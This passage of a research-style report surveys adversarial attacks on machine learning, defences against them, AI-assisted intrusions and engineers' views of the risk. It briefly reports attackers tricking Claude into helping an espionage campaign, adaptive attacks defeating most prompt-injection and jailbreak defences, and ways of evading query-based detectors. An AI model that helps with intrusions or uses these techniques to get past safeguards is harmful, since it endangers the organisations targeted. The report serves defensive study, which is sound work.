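| Postmark e-mail connector for AI agents (September 2025) | Koi Research, a security firm | Copies of users' e-mails | Ordinary software: a malicious package under a trusted name |
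| Copying of the language model Claude (February 2026) | Anthropic, its developer, which accused three Chinese companies | Some of the model's abilities, through about 16 million queries | The model's normal answers, through about 24,000 accounts |

### The case that real attackers keep things simple

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that criminals rarely use the methods researchers study. A gradient-based attack calculates which small changes to an input will affect the model's output most, as the card fraudster did with the weights of a linear model. According to the paper, real attackers guess, rely on their knowledge of the field, or bypass the model. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% tested on images and only 20% used a real system. The argument rests mainly on three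 case studies.

Facebook's spam defence runs several checks before a classifier judges the content of a post. They test whether a script is sending the post, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether the account behaves like a spammer's. A blocked user usually cannot tell which check was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. An attacker who wanted to submit thousands of slightly altered images and learn from the responses would first have to get past the check for scripts. This description comes from Facebook's own experience and includes no success rates, so it explains why such an attack would be difficult but not how much spam gets through.

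The phishing detector that sends uncertain pages to analysts provides more direct evidence. Among the 100 possible adversarial examples that the researchers found there, the attackers had changed the style of the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23, cropped the image in 20, and left the name out in 16. A phisher can do all of this with a basic image editor and no knowledge of the model.

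The remaining case is a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries. The winners used 320 and the fourth team used 9,982, about 31 times as many, but the fourth team had automated its queries, which probably took little effort. The person in third place, working alone, finished in 12 days with 608 queries, while the two winners took all 42 days. Days are also a rough measure, because the winners deliberately waited to see how their rivals were doing.

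Apruzzese and colleagues attribute attackers' preference for simple methods to cost. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that can produce many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, not computing an adversarial example. If blurring a logo works often enough, a criminal has no reason to pay for a more sophisticated method.

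This is convincing for spam and phishing, where attackers want to succeed on a large scale for little money. A state that wants to hide its aircraft or disrupt a rival's power grid needs to succeed only a few times and can spend far more on each attempt. None of the three cases involves such an attacker. Simple methods can also be just as harmful. The tax fraudsters in Shanghai seem to have needed only photographs, animation and a doctored phone.

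### How much a thin record proves

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The search would have missed many relevant cases, because a journalist who writes about a fooled face scanner is unlikely to use either term. Even a better search can only find attacks that someone noticed, recognised as attacks and made public.

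Attacks usually go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. The 100 phishing pages were found because a security company kept its detector's inputs and let the researchers examine thousands of them by hand. An organisation that discards its inputs, or never checks them, cannot find such cases.

Victims also have little reason to disclose attacks. A bank that admits its fraud model has a weakness invites more fraud, and people outside McAfee might never have heard of the VirusTotal uploads if its researchers had not reported them. Some engineers say in surveys that attackers have targeted their models, but they usually don't give enough detail to trace the case.

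Attacks that resemble ordinary errors are the hardest to recognise. Hospital staff did not realise that Epic's sepsis model was missing two-thirds of patients with sepsis, so they would hardly have noticed if an attacker had made it miss a few more. Apruzzese and colleagues had the altered pages but could not be certain whether an attacker had guessed or used a gradient, and they acknowledge that their evidence therefore does not fully support their paper's title.

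The strength of these objections depends on how conspicuous an attack would be. Let r be the probability that someone notices an attack, recognises it and publishes it. If n attacks take place, and each is equally likely to come to light, the chance that none appears in the record is

(1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurance fraud using altered medical images has a 1% chance of being recorded (r = 0.01). Even after 100 such frauds, there would be a 37% chance that none had been recorded. If r is 0.5 for an attack that makes a model black out a city, the chance that none had been recorded after five attacks would be only 3%. The absence of recorded blackouts or fleet-wide taxi crashes is therefore fairly good evidence that attackers have seldom or never caused one through a model, while the absence of recorded fraud against insurers' image models is hardly any evidence that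 such fraud is rare.

### Attackers with AI tools

The record of past attacks is also a poor guide to future ones if attacks are becoming easier to carry out. Criminals and states already use AI to attack ordinary computers, which is different from attacking a model. In July 2025 Ukrainian authorities reported LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to write commands for each computer it infects. They attributed it to APT28, a Russian state-backed group. According to MITRE, it targeted Ukraine's security and defence sector and arrived by e-mail from a compromised government account. The malware collected files to send to the attackers, but MITRE does not report how many they obtained.

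In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. In November it described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, including financial institutions, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did most of the work in that campaign, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic detected both cases from the use of its own product and is the main source for them. The attackers got into their victims' networks by ordinary means and did not need to fool any model in those networks. In the espionage case, however, they did have to trick Claude into helping.

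The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured how well AI systems can carry out such intrusions without human help. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), it tested models on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 14 hours for a human expert. With the same computing budget, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. In a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps of the company network attack in three of ten attempts.

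The simulated networks had no defenders, so a well-guarded hospital or power company would be a harder target. But developers have released stronger models since the spring, and the results for industrial systems in particular may already be out of date.

These findings about access are a reason to expect more attempts (N) and a larger share that gain access (a) in the estimate of harmful events per year, N × a × s × h. They have no direct bearing on how often an altered scan fools a model (s). Access was the main obstacle in many of the laboratory attacks, such as those on CT scans and water plants, so easier intrusion could make them more practical. Agents that completed evasion tests on a clinical model for about $10 showed that AI can also write the attack itself. Sophos's cost argument is weaker if a coding model can build the varied attack tools that used to require skilled engineers.

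Cheaper tools also help with ordinary crime, and encrypting a hospital's records for ransom will often pay better than attacking its models. Tampering with scans makes more sense for someone who wants to harm a particular patient or stay hidden for months, and such attacks are among the least likely to be recorded.

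## How well defences and fallback arrangements work

Engineers can make a model harder to fool, or they can limit the damage when someone fools it. Researchers have measured how well the first approach works much more carefully than the second, though mostly on small photographs.

### Training a model to resist evasion

Ordinary training picks the parameters ω that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how far the model's answer f(x, ω) is from the correct label y. Adversarial training picks the parameters that do best against the worst change an attacker could make to each input:

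min over ω of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ, ω), y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The inner step finds the change δ that increases the loss most, and the outer step adjusts ω to reduce the loss on the changed input.

For a linear model such as the bank's, the inner step needs no search, because the worst shift in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is smaller for the single-feature model, so adversarial training favours it over an equally accurate model with 100 small weights. The single-feature model is the wrong choice if fraudsters can change one feature by a lot, so the protection depends on the engineer correctly guessing what attackers can change.

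A neural network has no such formula, so the training program searches for the worst change step by step. Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Madry and colleagues (2018) used seven search steps, so training took about eight times as much computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that one well-chosen step can work about as well, with roughly twice the computation of ordinary training. The most robust models also need far more data. In 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues trained one on 50 million generated images, a thousand times the number of real ones.

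RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares such models using a fixed set of strong attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3%. An ordinary model on the leaderboard correctly classifies 94.8% of unaltered images and none of the attacked ones. A model by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), among the strongest entries, correctly classifies 93.7% of unaltered images and 73.7% of attacked ones. This is a big improvement, but the model still gets about one attacked image in four wrong, and a better attack could only increase that share. The test also doesn't measure resistance to poisoning or to pixel changes larger than 3%.

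### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network by about eight percentage points. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for some data, no training method can achieve both the highest clean accuracy and robustness to attack. Suppose a fraud model has one strong feature that is always +1 or −1 and points to the right answer for 90% of payments. It also has 100 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.2 in the right direction. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a model that uses it is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.4 can shift that average from 0.2 to −0.2, and the model is then right only 2.3% of the time. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

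For photographs, accuracy and robustness seem to be compatible in principle. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that any two CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, while the attacker can change each value by only 0.031. An attack therefore cannot turn an image into one from another class in the collection, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images must exist, although present methods don't find it. Perfect robustness may still be the wrong target. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also misclassify about 10% of attacked images, because some no longer look like what they were.

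The trade-off on photographs thus comes mostly from the limits of current methods. Engineers should be more pessimistic about payments and sensor readings, because a fraudulent payment can be almost identical to a genuine one.

### Guarantees and broken detectors

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, the program adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies would vote for the winner, the answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

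R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.5. The program can only estimate p, so Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image to get a reliable lower bound on it.

On ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, their model was correct with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of images. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in an image, that radius allows each value to change by only 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level. Turning a single pixel from black to white exceeds it, so the guarantee does not cover a sticker or a patch. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the original answer was right. Shi and colleagues add that guarantees of this kind may not match how an attacker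 distorts electricity data over time.

Other researchers tried to detect adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner broke ten published detectors. A detector is another model, so an attacker can search for an input that fools both the detector and the classifier. Most of the detectors had done well in their original tests because the attacks in those tests weren't designed to evade them.

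Researchers have repeatedly broken other defences too. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defences worked mainly by making it hard to calculate which changes to an input would help an attacker. They got round six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences meant to stop prompt injection or stop users getting round a language model's restrictions. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most.

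These attackers knew how the defence worked and could try repeatedly. A detector may do better against an outsider who cannot see its response, just as the cars resisted stickers designed on other models. Engineers should still treat a defence as untested if it has faced only non-adaptive attacks.

### Defences around the model

Most other defences leave the model alone and restrict what reaches it or what it can do.

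| Defence | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Control of data sources | Poisoning through files that outsiders can change | Poison already in a trusted source, and all evasion |
| Limits on queries | Model stealing, and evasion that needs many answers | Evasion prepared on a substitute model |
| Physical plausibility checks | False readings that contradict each other | False readings that agree |
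| Independent sensors | Tampering with one sensor or its connection | Tampering that reaches or fools both |
| Limits on commands | Extreme or sudden commands | Harmful commands within the limits |
| Human review | Outputs that look wrong | Outputs that look plausible |
| Fallback | Continuing harm from an attack that staff have noticed | Attacks that nobody notices |

Developers need to control their data sources because a web address can change owners. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for $60, they could have bought enough expired addresses to replace 0.01% of the images in either of two large training collections. Developers can block these replacements by recording a digital fingerprint of each file and rejecting downloads that don't match it. Because the match must be exact, the check also rejects images that their owners have only resized. It can't detect a file that was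 already poisoned when the developer recorded the fingerprint.

Query limits have done badly against attackers who adapt. Some systems look for runs of similar queries, a sign that someone is searching for an adversarial example. Feng and colleagues (2023) first probed such systems to learn what they counted as similar, then used what they learned to space out their queries. Their attacks' success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several data sets. A simple cap per account can also fail. The accounts used to copy Claude sent, on average, fewer than 700 queries each.

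In the laboratory attacks on power grids and water plants, physical plausibility checks stopped simple attacks, but attackers who knew the rules could satisfy them. Alber and colleagues tried a similar check on medical language models, comparing the models' statements with a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but another score they reported implies that about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless.

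A second sensor helps less if one object can fool both. In 2021 Cao and colleagues designed 3D-printable objects that cameras and laser scanners both failed to detect. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against methods that self-driving cars use to combine the two sensors. The waterworks' separate chlorine sensor avoids this problem because it measures the result of the dose.

Limits on commands matter most where a model can send them to equipment. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In 26% of operational AI deployments in industry, the AI could write data or commands back to control systems, and in another 26% the respondents did not know whether it could. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, recommends rejecting values outside the equipment's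 limits, capping how fast a value can change, and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes.

These are recommendations, not test results, and they would miss some gradual, harmful changes. Suppose the waterworks allows a chlorine dose between 1 and 4 milligrams per litre and a change of at most 0.2 an hour. A command to jump from 2 to 10 would break both rules. But a corrupted model could lower the dose from 2 to 1 over five hours without breaking either, even if the incoming water needed 2.

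### A false forecast, step by step

Shi and colleagues, whose laboratory attacks on demand forecasts were described earlier, also built a defence that combines several of these ideas. It is meant for cases where an intruder controls some smart meters and sends false readings to a utility. A detector first checks each batch of recent readings and the forecasts the model makes from it, partly by having the model "predict" readings that have already arrived. The best of the tested methods for combining this evidence caught 96.2% of false batches and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean ones.

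If the detector rejects a batch, the program looks for a similar period in the customer's clean history and uses it to smooth out suspicious fluctuations. If it finds no close enough match, it instead uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent demand will continue. Detection and repair took at most 14.5 milliseconds, within the researchers' 16-millisecond limit.

Of 1,000 false batches in an ordinary season, about 38 would get past the detector, 906 would go to repair and 56 to the persistence forecast. Repair reduced the squared distortion of the readings by 61.8%. The typical size of the distortion is the square root of this measure, so it fell by only about 38%, and much of the false signal remained.

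Repair worked less well during rare events, when only 55% of rejected batches had a close enough match and repair reduced the typical distortion by about 16%. The remaining batches went to the persistence forecast, which is probably least accurate in a sudden heatwave, when demand stops resembling the recent past. Shi and colleagues do not report the fallback's error. They also tested the detector only on the two kinds of attack they had trained it on, and not on attacks designed to evade it, so the 96.2% figure probably overstates how well it would work against a determined attacker.

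The operator also has to decide whether to believe an alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a utility makes one forecast an hour and that ten of the year's 8,760 forecasts use false data. The detector would raise about 10 true alarms and 193 false ones, so only 5% of alarms would be real. Suppose also that the model's forecast is off by 3% with clean data and 12% with false data, while a conventional forecast based on the same day last week is off by 4.5%. If q is the probability that the data are false, reverting to the conventional forecast reduces the expected error when

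3(1 − q) + 12q > 4.5, or q > 1/6

A single alarm does not reach that level. But suppose readings from a substation meter that the intruder cannot reach conflict with those from the smart meters in 90% of attacks and 1% of ordinary cases. When both checks raise an alarm, the probability of an attack is about 82%, and the operator should revert. The independent check makes the detector much more useful, even though the detector catches no more attacks.

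### People as a safeguard

Many arrangements end with a person who approves the output. The mammogram experiment showed how far wrong advice can mislead even experienced radiologists. Other studies have also found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid. Those with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it. The students were not trained operators, but a 2012 review of clinical studies by Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, a smaller effect in the same direction.

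Attacks are also harder for a reviewer to catch when they are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer who approves a thousand sound recommendations for every corrupted one has an even harder task.

Review can work better if the person has to think before seeing the model's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it, though they liked these designs less. The reviewer also needs evidence that the model did not supply. Shi and colleagues tested a language model that searches equipment logs for signs of attack and must cite the exact lines, while a person makes the final decision. It found 14 of 18 simulated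 attacks with five false alarms in 30 days, while fixed rules found 11 with eight false alarms. The tests covered missing and garbled lines, but not instructions that an attacker might plant in the logs.

### Working without the model

A fallback requires staff who can still do the job. The colonoscopy study suggested that doctors may get worse at finding growths unaided after getting used to AI. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact despite years of using automation. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position, planning the next step and recognising failed instruments. If the same is true at a waterworks, operators might remember how to turn the valve but struggle to work out the right dose.

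*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an OT Cyber Coalition report of 17 November 2026 calling for more resilient infrastructure, cites a SANS survey on industrial fallback. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's (2026) article *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

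The number and the wording match SANS's 2026 survey of industrial security, which had 696 respondents. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026) reports that the survey asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Of the respondents, 15% said they could, 34% said they were partly capable and 40% did not know. Only about 11% gave any other answer, so the survey does not show that 85% of plants would fail. Excluding those who did not know, about a quarter said they were fully capable.

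The situation in the question is also much worse than switching off a model. A utility that stops trusting its demand forecaster still has its control screens, and can probably go back to last week's figures. The 15% is more relevant to an attack that makes staff distrust the whole control system.

Security chiefs who answered the same survey were far more confident, though they were a smaller group and answered a different question. All of them expected their plants to keep running if the office network were completely compromised, with 62% expecting to rely temporarily on manual controls. But their confidence seems poorly founded, because they also said that only 58% of their exercises required the plant managers, engineers and operators who would have to do the manual work to take part.

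More organisations have fallback plans than can rely on them. In 2023 the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running industrial systems in a reduced or manual capacity. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that only a third of organisations tested or simulated recovery of their industrial systems, and 16% never formally tested their resilience plans. Practice may speed recovery. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that 46% of organisations that tested their plans yearly and included industrial systems in them said they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are self-assessments, and organisations that practise probably also have more money and staff.

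### More defence research, or better products

Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that researchers get too little credit for defences. Among the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, Zhang counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Part of the argument is that a new attack only has to work once, under conditions its inventor chose, while a defence has to withstand every later attack without making the model slow or inaccurate. Many defences have been broken, which supports this point.

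The count is weaker evidence because it depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Before duplicates are removed, the ratio is 1.40. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out one review of certified defences instead raises it to 1.92. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews do not measure the field's total output. Even a reliable ratio would not show how many defence papers the field needs.

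Zhang also considers the objection that usable products are scarce, not papers. Many defences slow a system down, require new hardware or are hard to fit into existing work, and companies may use others without publishing them. Zhang accepts that this may be the main obstacle in some areas, but replies that private defences do not help other engineers learn what works.

For industrial systems, the objection seems the stronger argument. Range limits, separate sensors and manual drills are old ideas, and another paper proposing them would add little. Engineers lack evidence that these defences work against an attacker in a real plant. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) describes a vendor-sponsored survey in which just over a third of respondents had controls to protect AI tools and models from manipulation, but only 7.6% said testing had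 made them very confident in those controls.

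## What engineers say about the risk in surveys and interviews

The people who build a model only defend it if they or their managers think an attack is worth preparing for. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have asked these people about the risk, and most of those who answered were not very worried. This may be because they know their systems well enough to rule out most attacks, or because they are unfamiliar with the attacks. These explanations lead to opposite advice, so it matters what reasons engineers give and whether those reasons are sound.

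### Who answered

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. They spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 said the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. The paper's introduction puts the figure at 25 of 28, apparently because it also counts the three government bodies that did not properly answer.

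*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports 94 completed online questionnaires, or 83 after the researchers removed students. Of the 83 respondents, 65% rated securing their models as important or very important, but 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks that the questionnaire listed and briefly explained, which included poisoning and evasion. Later papers disagree about the sample size. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as interviews with 72 people.

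The questionnaire was introduced as being about security and privacy, and only 6% of the 1,471 people who opened the link finished it. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to finish, so the share of all engineers who have never heard of these attacks may well be higher than 24%. The paper's median "awareness score" of 0.39 is harder to interpret. The researchers set the least aware respondent to 0 and the most aware to 1, so a group of only experts could have the same median.

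Two interview studies went into more depth. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw how their system worked and mark where someone could attack it. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for an average of 80 minutes each. Mink's team recruited through a freelancing site and did not mention security in the advertisement, so their sample is less likely than the others to over-represent people who already cared about security.

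The survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues is the largest study in the table. It was anonymous and unpaid, and the researchers recruited many participants through direct messages in online machine learning communities.

| Study | Who took part | From mission-critical fields | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | 10 in cybersecurity, 5 in health care, 4 in government, 2 in banking | Experienced users of machine learning, no start-ups |
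| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 practitioners | Unclear; customer data and connected devices were the most common fields | People already interested in security |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 staff of small firms | 4 in cybersecurity, 3 in health care | European start-ups only |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | 18 in health care, 15 in IT security, 7 in finance and insurance | Active members of online communities |
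| Mink and colleagues | 21 practitioners | 2 in defence, 1 each in banking, government finance, telecoms, and oil and gas | Young people who use a freelancing site |

These numbers are too small to describe any one sector. Even if the 18 health-care respondents were a random sample and none had seen an attack, the share of people in their field who had seen one could still be as high as 15%. The two interview studies and the Microsoft study list their participants' fields, and none includes anyone from a power grid, a waterworks or a railway. Large companies are also hard to study. Two multinationals declined to take part in the study by Bieringer and colleagues after internal risk assessments.

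The answers also seem to date from 2023 or earlier, before many organisations had connected language models to their records and e-mail. The 139-person survey covered poisoning, backdoors, evasion, membership inference and model stealing, but not prompt injection.

### Attacks that engineers say they have seen

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 of the 139 practitioners (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented an AI system they worked with, but only five, or 3.6% of the sample, described an identifiable ML-specific attack. Of the other 19, nine wrote nothing or too little to interpret. Six described data breaches, which the researchers assume had nothing to do with a model, and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency.

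Some of the five cases are doubtful too, because somebody apparently meant to mislead a model in only three of them. Two people reported self-driving cars whose image-recognition errors led to dangerous path planning, but they doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A third described job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two cases were poisoning. One respondent said only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other case, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation threatened them.

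The true rate could be higher or lower. About 35 of the respondents were academics without industry experience, who had little chance of seeing an attack on a working product. Without them, the five cases would be 4.8% of the sample. The survey also counts only attacks that somebody noticed. But nine people declined to take part after looking at the questionnaire because they knew too little, had not encountered the problem or thought it irrelevant to their work. If many others ignored the invitation for the same reasons, the survey overstates how common attacks are.

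49.6% of respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought one was likely or very likely. Most were more worried about other things. Before naming any attack, the researchers asked respondents about the most pressing security problems in their AI work. The answers included 21 mentions of ML-specific attacks, 35 of ordinary security problems such as access control, and 52 of problems with data, including leaks and the difficulty of sharing it safely. A security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that phishing and malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

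By contrast, someone at a cybersecurity firm told Bieringer and colleagues about seeing many cases of criminals committing semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI or in the processes around it, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for it. This fits the recorded incidents, in which attackers mostly used simple methods. It also suggests that engineers who expect sophisticated attacks could overlook simple ones.

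### Why they think an attack matters or doesn't

Grosse and colleagues described each attack in two sentences, without naming it, and asked respondents to rate its relevance and explain the rating. The table gives some of the most common explanations, with the number of times each came up.

| Attack | Reasons for concern | Reasons for unconcern |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | It matters in this application (10); the model would perform worse (9) | Outsiders have no access to the data (14); it does not apply to this use (9); no attacker would be motivated or able (8) |
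| Evasion | The model would perform worse (11); the company would make wrong decisions (4) | Outsiders have no access to the data (11); it does not apply to this use (10); no attacker would be motivated or able (7) |
| Membership inference | It would expose private data (21) | It does not apply to this use (10); the data are not sensitive (9) |
| Model stealing | The company would lose intellectual property (8); a competitor would profit (5) | It does not apply to this use (13); outsiders cannot query the model (7) |

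The survey also included a fake attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Some respondents said they were very concerned about it, but average concern was well below that for the real attacks. Most respondents therefore seem to have read the descriptions and thought about them, so their reasons are more worth examining.

"No data access" was the most common reason for dismissing both poisoning and evasion, and it can be a good reason to dismiss poisoning. One respondent's company trained its models on clinical studies that it ran itself, so an outsider would have had little chance to interfere. That reasoning amounts to an informal threat model. Another respondent said that no one could access the training samples, but the people who collect and label them can, and in the sabotage case the labellers carried out the attack.

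The same reason is weaker for evasion, because the attacker only has to supply an input. A fraudster supplies the card payment, a malware author the file, and a clinic the photograph of the mole. One respondent relied on access controls, monitoring and encryption to stop anyone altering data. Those measures protect data the company already holds, but not a model that accepts inputs from the public. Five others dismissed evasion with arguments about training data, which evasion doesn't alter. Some had better reasons. One, who worked with podcast audio stored by several distributors, pointed out that an attacker would have to corrupt it at more than one of them.

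Seven of the 15 people interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues doubted that anyone had the motive or the ability to attack, including one in medicine who could not see what an attacker would gain from fooling the model. That may be true for some medical products, but an engineer who pictures only a hostile outsider will miss a dishonest customer, such as the dermatologist with the altered images.

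Some respondents worried less about model stealing because they replaced their models often, so a copy would soon lose its value. This makes sense if the thief wants to sell a rival product, but less so if the thief wants to use the copy to prepare evasion attacks, which can also work on later versions of the model.

Engineers feared poisoning most, both in this survey and in the one by Kumar and colleagues. In their survey, each organisation chose the attack that would affect it most, and ten chose poisoning while two chose adversarial examples. The reported choices add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so the counts contain a small error. Researchers, however, have mostly studied evasion. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. They also suggest that physical attacks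 ranked low because none of the organisations made things like cars or drones.

### Who puts safeguards in place

Grosse and colleagues also counted how many of seven kinds of safeguard each respondent's organisation had, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and procedures for responding to incidents. The count tended to be higher if the organisation had experienced a circumvention, if the respondent thought one was likely in the next year, or if the organisation had used models in production for longer. The number of employees made no clear difference.

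The result may mainly show that organisations add safeguards after any kind of breach, since only five of the 24 reported circumventions were identifiable attacks on a model. The cause could also run the other way, because organisations with better monitoring notice more attacks. Counting safeguards also doesn't measure how well they work. An organisation with good documentation and an untested incident plan scores two, while one with a single well-practised fallback scores one.

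Respondents who said they knew about ML-specific attacks also reported more safeguards. They may have persuaded their employers to act, or organisations that take the problem seriously may hire such people. The questionnaire measured awareness and safeguards at the same time, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What gets in the way

Nearly half of the people interviewed by Mink and colleagues did not know about attacks on models, and only one had ever implemented a defence. The paper describes three barriers: engineers have little reason or material to learn about the attacks, they cannot assess the risk to their own models, and their companies' goals and structure favour other work.

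Engineers learned what a project, a compliance course or a degree required, and these rarely included attacks on models. Their security training covered passwords and phishing. Most who had heard of the attacks had come across them by chance in a podcast or a blog, or in research papers they found hard to apply. Three had studied the subject at university, but none could describe a specific defence.

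Working in defence does not guarantee that an engineer hears about attacks on models. The two participants who had worked in the sector held very different views. One, a data scientist for a defence intelligence agency, said his team had to consider such attacks because "we see it all the time". He was the only participant who recalled being assigned a task that explicitly covered them and the only one whose colleagues specialised in them. His team still had to convince data suppliers that the threat was real. The other had worked on radar for a defence contractor and thought of computer science and cybersecurity as "completely separate fields".

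One participant in the energy sector had built models to classify oil and gas reserves. He was hearing about the danger for the first time and said he might look for a course. He usually did not help gather the data, and he followed whatever rules the company gave him. That may be adequate if someone else at the company checks the data, but he could not tell whether anyone did.

Only one participant had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none monitored deployed models for attacks. Several tried to break their models by hand. One offered colleagues a treat if they could find an input that made the model fail. This is a good way to find failures caused by odd formats and negative numbers, but it is unlikely to find an attack that slightly changes 100 features in exactly the right directions. Another participant compared each month's data with the previous month's, which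 might reveal large-scale poisoning but not a single altered input.

A bank manager gave the clearest example of misplaced confidence. His team's models used sensitive financial data to predict credit scores and property prices, and clients could submit inputs and see the results. He was not very concerned because the bank's security team would be the first line of defence. But clients are allowed to query the models, so the usual security measures would not stop one from using ordinary queries for membership inference. Mink and colleagues call his confidence misguided, though they did not test the models, so it is unclear how much a client could learn.

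Other interviewees also wrongly assumed that an attacker would first have to break into the infrastructure. One engineer thought that only someone who had broken into his company's servers could use an adversarial example, even though the company offered its models through a public interface. When Bieringer and colleagues asked about poisoning, one participant answered that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, but poisoned data can also arrive through a normal upload.

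**Company goals and structure.** Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues described project schedules so short that they left no time to develop defences. The data scientist in defence intelligence estimated that a capable team would need three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Some participants also objected to any loss of accuracy. An analyst who made economic predictions for government finance said that a bank would reject lower accuracy because it would lose money, and that security staff should adapt instead of the modellers. Another participant thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the alternative was the collapse of the project. Neither had worked out what an attack would cost, although the choice depends on that figure.

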